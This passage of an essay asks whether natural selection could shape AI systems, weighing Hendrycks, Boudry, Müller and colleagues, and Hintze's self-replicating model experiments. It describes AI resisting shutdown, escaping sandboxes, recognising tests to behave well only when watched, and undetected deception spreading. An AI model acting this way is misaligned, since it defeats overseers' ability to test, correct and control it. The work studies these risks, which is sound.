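Other explanations of such choices rely on the animal's condition. A hungry animal may value the same food differently from one that has just eaten, and *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* explains some apparent inconsistencies this way. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, found cycles in a model where an unchosen option still insures the animal against a run of bad luck. For example, an animal might hunt risky prey only while a reliable food source remains nearby. McNamara and colleagues' cycle, by contrast, doesn't require the animal's condition to change.

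None of this means that selection favours real inconsistency. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, an online response to the 2014 paper, points out that the available options give the animal information about the future, and that its choices resemble those of an agent that maximises utility. In the table above, the animal chooses "C now and A afterwards" over "A alone", which is reasonable. A trader couldn't use the animal as a money pump either, because if the trader swapped single foods and took the others away, the animal would value them at 6, 5 and 4, which is an ordinary ranking. BioEd Online's *why irrational choices can be rational* likewise concludes that the choices only look irrational.

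The reply is convincing. An agent that deliberated about its long-term energy gain would make the same choices that selection favors, so McNamara and colleagues' result isn't a case of the two disagreeing. It does show that an observer who sees a forager, or an AI system, make circular choices can't conclude that it is inconsistent without knowing which options it expects to have later.

Refusing a low offer in anger isn't inconsistent either, because it is what the angry responder prefers. Coin-flipping when risks are shared is harder to reconcile with the usual theory. An agent that prefers a random mixture of two acts to either act alone can be money-pumped in a different way. If it pays a little to toss a coin between the acts and then applies the same ranking to the result, it will prefer another toss to the act the coin picked, and will pay again. Selection would favour coin-flippers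 that act on the first toss, just as Gallow's agent would have done better to stick to its plan.

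## Whether AI systems are subject to this kind of selection

People train AI systems, switch them off and decide which ones to release, so it isn't obvious that anything like natural selection acts on them. But people also copy the systems that do well and build new ones from them. Researchers disagree about whether this is enough to give AI systems the dispositions that natural selection has given animals.

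### The argument that selection will favour selfish AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection may come to dominate how AI develops and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if their designers don't want that.

To show that selection acts on AI systems at all, he argues that they meet the three conditions given in the first section, in the form that the biologist Richard Lewontin gave them:

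- Variation: Hendrycks expects many AI systems and not a single dominant one, because armies, companies and private users need different things.
- Heredity: developers adapt existing models and imitate successful rivals, and even a model trained from scratch inherits architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Some similarity between versions is enough.
- Differences in success: users adopt systems that are accurate and efficient, and companies drop the rest.

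Hendrycks points out that web browsers also meet these conditions. Google's Chrome added features that attracted users, Microsoft's Internet Explorer lost its users, and Microsoft's newer browser uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. He adds that selection depends more on the number of generations than on the number of years, so it could change AI systems quickly if new versions appear within minutes of each other.

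People do not worry that browsers are selfish, so the premise about selfishness needs its own support. Hendrycks argues, as mentioned earlier, that competition rewards systems with weaker constraints. Suppose one company tells its AI system never to break the law, and another tells its system only not to get caught. Both systems earn 100 a month, but the lax one can gain another 5 through an illegal act that carries a 1 in 50 chance of a fine of 100. The act adds 3 on average, so the lax system earns 103. If each system's use grows in line with its earnings, the lax one doubles relative to the strict one in about two years. If the chance of a fine were 1 in 10, the lax system would obey the law and still earn 100. On average it never does worse than the strict one, provided that it judges risks correctly and that nobody rewards a visible constraint, as the conditional cooperators in Ao and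 Wu's model do.

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads the individual's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the individual intends this. Male lions, for example, kill cubs fathered by other males because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner, and this accounts for an estimated quarter of cub deaths. He writes that an AI system that takes over someone's job often behaves selfishly in the same sense.

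This broad definition makes the premise easier to accept but weakens what follows from it. A translation program that puts translators out of work spreads at their expense, but it does what its users ask, and nothing suggests that it would lie to them or resist a shutdown. Hendrycks's warning requires selection to favour systems that deceive people and gather power. Whether it does depends on what people reward when they choose between systems. He notes that a system can spread by being useful or by merely appearing useful.

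### Wild animals and bred ones

According to Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that AI systems have no reason to develop a human-like drive for dominance, because natural selection did not produce these systems. On this view, people who expect such drives are projecting their own nature onto machines.

The argument shows that an AI system needn't have the survival instinct that animals inherit. It doesn't rule out a system working out that survival serves its goals, or selection acting on AI systems in future.

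Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they regard these as a bare minimum for natural selection. Most computer viruses copy themselves at different rates without mutating, and empires grow at different rates without clearly reproducing. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore places evolving populations along several dimensions, such as how faithfully individuals copy themselves, how smoothly fitness varies with small changes, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. A population can be close to the textbook case of natural selection on some dimensions and far from it on others.

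Boudry and Friederich expect AI development to differ from the textbook case in these ways:

| | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random copying errors and recombination | Possibly copying errors, but largely changes that designers make |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large, including designs from scratch |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | From any earlier or rival system |
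| Guidance | None | Designers who foresee some effects of their changes |

Inheritance from rivals matters because it lets a useful trait spread without the rest of the system that first had it. A company can adopt a training method from a competitor's deceptive model without adopting the deception. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference from natural selection is that intelligent designers guide AI development, which they compare to animal breeding.

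An animal is domesticated when humans control its reproduction, according to Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*. House cats are only partly domesticated, because many roam and choose their own mates. Breeders don't breed dogs that attack people. Some breeds are aggressive towards other animals, but only because their breeders wanted that.

Breeding against a trait works only if it outweighs the trait's reproductive advantage. Suppose aggressive dogs would have 10 per cent more puppies than gentle ones if people left them alone. If breeders remove half the aggressive dogs before they mate, the ratio of aggressive to gentle dogs falls by 45 per cent per generation, to about 1/400 of its original value after ten generations. Breeders have to remove more than one in eleven aggressive dogs to make aggression rarer. If they remove only 5 per cent, aggressive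 dogs still leave about 4.5 per cent more puppies than gentle ones, and aggression spreads.

For this reason, Boudry and Friederich doubt that even ruthless market competition would necessarily produce selfish AI. Companies compete to sell what customers want, and customers may want obedient AI. But they agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision, selection could favour dominant, power-hungry systems that resist being switched off.

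### Whether breeders can stay in control

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think that selection is a nearer danger. Their article *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people control reproduction and decide what counts as success. In an ecosystem scenario, nobody sets the standard, and whatever copies itself best spreads.

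Breeders can lose control too, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Farmers chose animals for traits that don't affect whether people can control their reproduction, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, and a more capable system may be better at deceiving people and escaping control.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers with the example of chess computers. (A version of his response appeared in Quillette in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*.) Programmers have improved these computers for decades, and they now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control. The example supports his claim that ability alone doesn't bring a desire to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it can't affect its own reproduction, however well it plays. Müller and colleagues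 are worried about systems that write software and operate computers, which can affect theirs.

They also warn that imperfect control selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million self-copying programs have spread across the internet, and one hides better than the rest. In each round, defenders delete 99 per cent of the ordinary programs but only 40 per cent of the hidden type, and every survivor makes one copy. After four rounds, the ordinary programs are practically gone, and there are on average two of the hidden type. After fifty rounds, there are on average about 9,100. If the defenders had done nothing, the hidden type would have remained one in a million.

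Boudry accepts that feral systems would be very hard to eradicate. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with neither side winning for good, and he points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But parasites usually need their hosts, so the comparison doesn't fit an AI population that could run without people. In Lo and Zhao's model, humans have some protection only as long as AI lineages depend on them.

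Another disagreement is about who does the selecting. Müller and colleagues object that Boudry and Friederich assume centralised control, even though some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to copy and modify. Platforms may then select for systems that hold users' attention, and criminals for systems that attack well. Boudry replies that animals, too, have always had many breeders with different aims. A wider range of aims makes it less likely that all systems will develop in the same direction. If a system becomes manipulative because someone wanted a manipulative system, he blames human intentions rather than blind evolution.

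He is right about the cause, but the distinction matters less for predicting how the systems will behave. A system that spreads because it holds people's attention will be good at holding attention, whether a company designed it to do that or only kept the version that scored best.

Müller and colleagues disagree with Boudry in the same way about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that improves coding agents. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests that version on coding tasks. Müller and colleagues see the program as a step towards an ecosystem scenario. Boudry objects that people set the tests that mostly determine which agents have offspring.

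In *Reply to Boudry*, published in July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered a shorter version of Boudry's criticism. They argue that people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, which limits how well tests can rule out rare disasters. If a system does something dangerous once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. With a million conversations a day, the system would do it about a hundred times a day.

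Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged animals by what they could see, and knew nothing about genes until recently. That is true, but a dog with a rare fault passes it on to a few puppies, whereas a fault in a model is in every copy from the first day.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, think regulators can't act on the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing a whole deployed system's ability to evolve, separately from existing checks of whether a model is capable, biased or deceptive.

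### Language models that copy themselves

As evidence that the danger is close, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they broke into computers to do so. Hintze (2026) explains in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that this isn't yet evolution, because a system that copies its weight file makes an exact copy. Selection can still make one existing model more common than another, but there are no new variants to select from.

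To find out whether language models could evolve, Hintze built tiny ones that reproduce with errors. When prompted with a fixed phrase, each model writes a text, which he calls its genome. The genome is a program that trains a new model to write the same text. The model chooses each character partly at random, so it sometimes makes a mistake, which the new model inherits. The programs run in a sealed environment, where they have no network access and can't copy a parent's file.

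The simplest of these models wrote exact copies of its genome in 43 of 60 attempts over three generations. The other 17 copies all contained fatal errors, because almost any change breaks a program that consists entirely of code. When Hintze added text that the program ignores, a harmless error in that text passed to all 20 children and then to all 20 children of one of them, which is the heritable variation that Lewontin's conditions require.

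Hintze then let a hundred models compete. Each received the same amount of computing power, which it used first to train itself and then to produce offspring. He deliberately started with a poor copier, which wrote exact copies only about 5.5 per cent of the time. After 16 generations, the rate was 92 per cent. Two mutations caused the improvement, and every working model in the final generation had inherited both.

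In another run, models reproduced in proportion to how little training they used to make a copy. A mutant that barely trained its copy took 99 of the 100 parent slots in one generation. None of its offspring could reproduce, so the population died out in the next. A type can therefore leave the most immediate copies and still end its lineage, as the risky foragers did when they all had a bad season at once.

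Hintze also followed three single lineages to see what happens to traits that selection doesn't act on. One lineage started with a hundred facts, all of which it could recall. Selection acted only on how accurately and efficiently it copied itself. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines containing facts had changed, and the model answered 84 questions correctly. Another lineage carried the instructions for a simple game in which the player catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. Selection acted on the score, which rose from 47.5 per cent to 100 per cent in 107 steps, but parts of the copying program deteriorated because they didn't affect the score. Unselected goals drifted in the same way in the earlier example of systems that design their successors.

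The experiment with a hundred models also suggests a limit on evolution. Selection favoured accurate copying, and a language model, unlike any organism, can reduce its copying errors to zero, after which it stops evolving. Its offspring would resemble the locked copies in Harris's theory.

These models had between about 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters, far fewer than commercial ones. Five of nine flagship models wrote a working replicator of this kind on request, as did two of seven smaller models with published weights. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had written all the code for the study as a coding assistant, but its provider's filter blocked a direct request for a self-replicating program. Hintze concludes that a large model can't yet feasibly reproduce by teaching a successor. By this method, one of the smallest ordinary language models passed on its genome almost exactly but only part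 of its knowledge, and the teaching took billions of words or word fragments and days of processing.

The experiments show that language models can evolve when somebody builds the right environment. They don't test whether such models become spiteful, vengeful or deceptive.

### Which departures could apply to present systems

People do most of the selecting among today's AI systems, as in a breeder scenario. Under the right conditions, their choices can still produce the dispositions on which selection and rational choice differ.

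Nobody can predict a model's future behaviour from its weights, and the agent cards mentioned earlier don't certify its limits. But others can often test a copy of the model before dealing with it, which they can't do with a human stranger. In the offer example, a proposer could make a low offer to a copy of the responder a hundred times and count the refusals. A temper spread in that example if proposers could detect it more than 40 per cent of the time, so selection could plausibly favour visible stubbornness in AI systems that bargain. However, the responder's owner could make such tests unreliable by giving it new instructions before the real negotiation.

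Testing reveals much less about rare or hidden behaviour than about common, visible behaviour. If test scores and real value both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.8, which is high, about one in five models that score above average are worse than average in reality. Developers who keep building on the models that pass can preserve some harmful traits unless they change the tests to catch them.

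Whether selection favors spite depends on how many rivals a system has and whether it can hurt them. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and Hendrycks expects companies with weaker designs to copy stronger ones, which would reward relative success, as with the two sellers. But a chatbot answering a customer's question cannot make a rival's answers worse. It could if it graded the rival's work or if both edited the same software. Suppose sabotage lowers a model's own score by 1 and one rival's by 3. With two rivals, their average score falls by 1.5, so the saboteur's relative position improves. With five, the average falls by only 0.6, so its relative position worsens. Training tournaments between a few agents are therefore a likelier source of spite than the ordinary market.

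Copies of a model often work together, because a company can put many of them on the same task. If 60 per cent of a model's interactions are with its own team of copies and the rest are random, *s* is 0.6. That is high enough for cooperation to take over in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, provided that people run more copies of models whose teams succeed. But not all AI teams consist of copies. Boudry cites the researcher Eric Drexler, who describes systems that combine dozens of specialised models for short tasks.

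Copies of an AI system that cooperate with each other won't necessarily cooperate with people. Readers commenting on Boudry's essay raised the case of a system of AI agents that ran on OpenAI models, broke out of an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nothing suggests that selection for teamwork caused this, but if selection did favour teamwork among copies, it would do so whether or not people approved of what the team was doing.

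Copies also share many of their risks, since a company can retrain or withdraw a whole model because of what a few copies did. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut once in ten million conversations. With a million conversations a day, this happens about once every ten days. If people notice and withdraw the model, every copy disappears, including those that behaved well, so a shortcut that is almost risk-free for a single copy soon ends the whole lineage. Selection by withdrawal can therefore suppress even rare misconduct, as long as people can see it.

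Shared risks could also favour randomised behaviour. Like most language models in ordinary use, Hintze's models choose their output partly at random, so copies with the same instructions can act differently. A lineage could therefore help people in some cases and not in others, as Lo and Zhao's insurance argument requires. But few events destroy a lineage permanently, because developers keep backups. Hendrycks makes a related argument that a varied population of AI systems would withstand shocks better than a uniform one, just as planting different seeds keeps one disease from destroying a field.

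### What changes when the systems can reason about selection

An AI system can read about how its developers test and choose models, whereas a dog doesn't know what its breeder selects for. An AI system can also help produce the variation that selection acts on. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares this to the way bacteria can gain resistance by taking genes from other bacteria, without waiting for the right mutation. Müller and colleagues argue that a language model could predict which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find the code for them.

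Understanding a problem makes a large difference when an improvement requires two changes that are each fatal alone. If each change occurs at random in one copy out of a thousand, both occur together in one out of a million. A lineage that makes 10,000 copies per generation would need about a hundred generations to find the improvement. A system that understands the problem could make both changes at once.

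Reasoning could also protect a trait from being selected against. In the dog example, breeders had to remove more than one in eleven aggressive dogs to stop aggression from spreading. Suppose developers' tests would otherwise catch half of the harmful AI systems, but those systems recognise nine tests out of ten and behave well in them. The developers then catch only about 5 per cent. If the harmful trait brings a 10 per cent advantage in use, as aggression did for the dogs, it spreads even though developers select against it in every generation.

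Boudry doesn't think current AI systems have goals that would give them a reason to deceive people. He describes an AI system's goal as a narrow target that depends on context, unlike an animal's lasting drives. When a language model seems deceptive, he argues, it is continuing a story in the way its training data suggest. Its future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone once it is in use. He adds that AI companies retrain models that deceive people, so deception is currently a disadvantage.

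Boudry's point holds for a single running copy, but less well for a series of versions. Developers and users choose between versions partly by how much they like the answers, so a version that misleads people without their noticing can have more successors than an honest one. The version need not intend to deceive. Boudry gives the example of a moth whose wing pattern fools predators without the moth knowing it. Retraining removes the deception that people detect, but selection could still favour deception that goes undetected.

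A system that did have its own goals would face a choice that no animal faces. Hintze asks whether a capable model would prefer to copy itself exactly or to reproduce imperfectly and keep the chance to adapt. An agent that wants to preserve its goals has reason to copy itself exactly, but its lineage, like that of the designer who built only successors with the same goal, may then fall behind rivals that can change.

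People can reason about selection too, and agree on rules. Müller and colleagues want humans to keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. Boudry rejects their appeal to the precautionary principle because banning a useful technology can also do harm. But he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.
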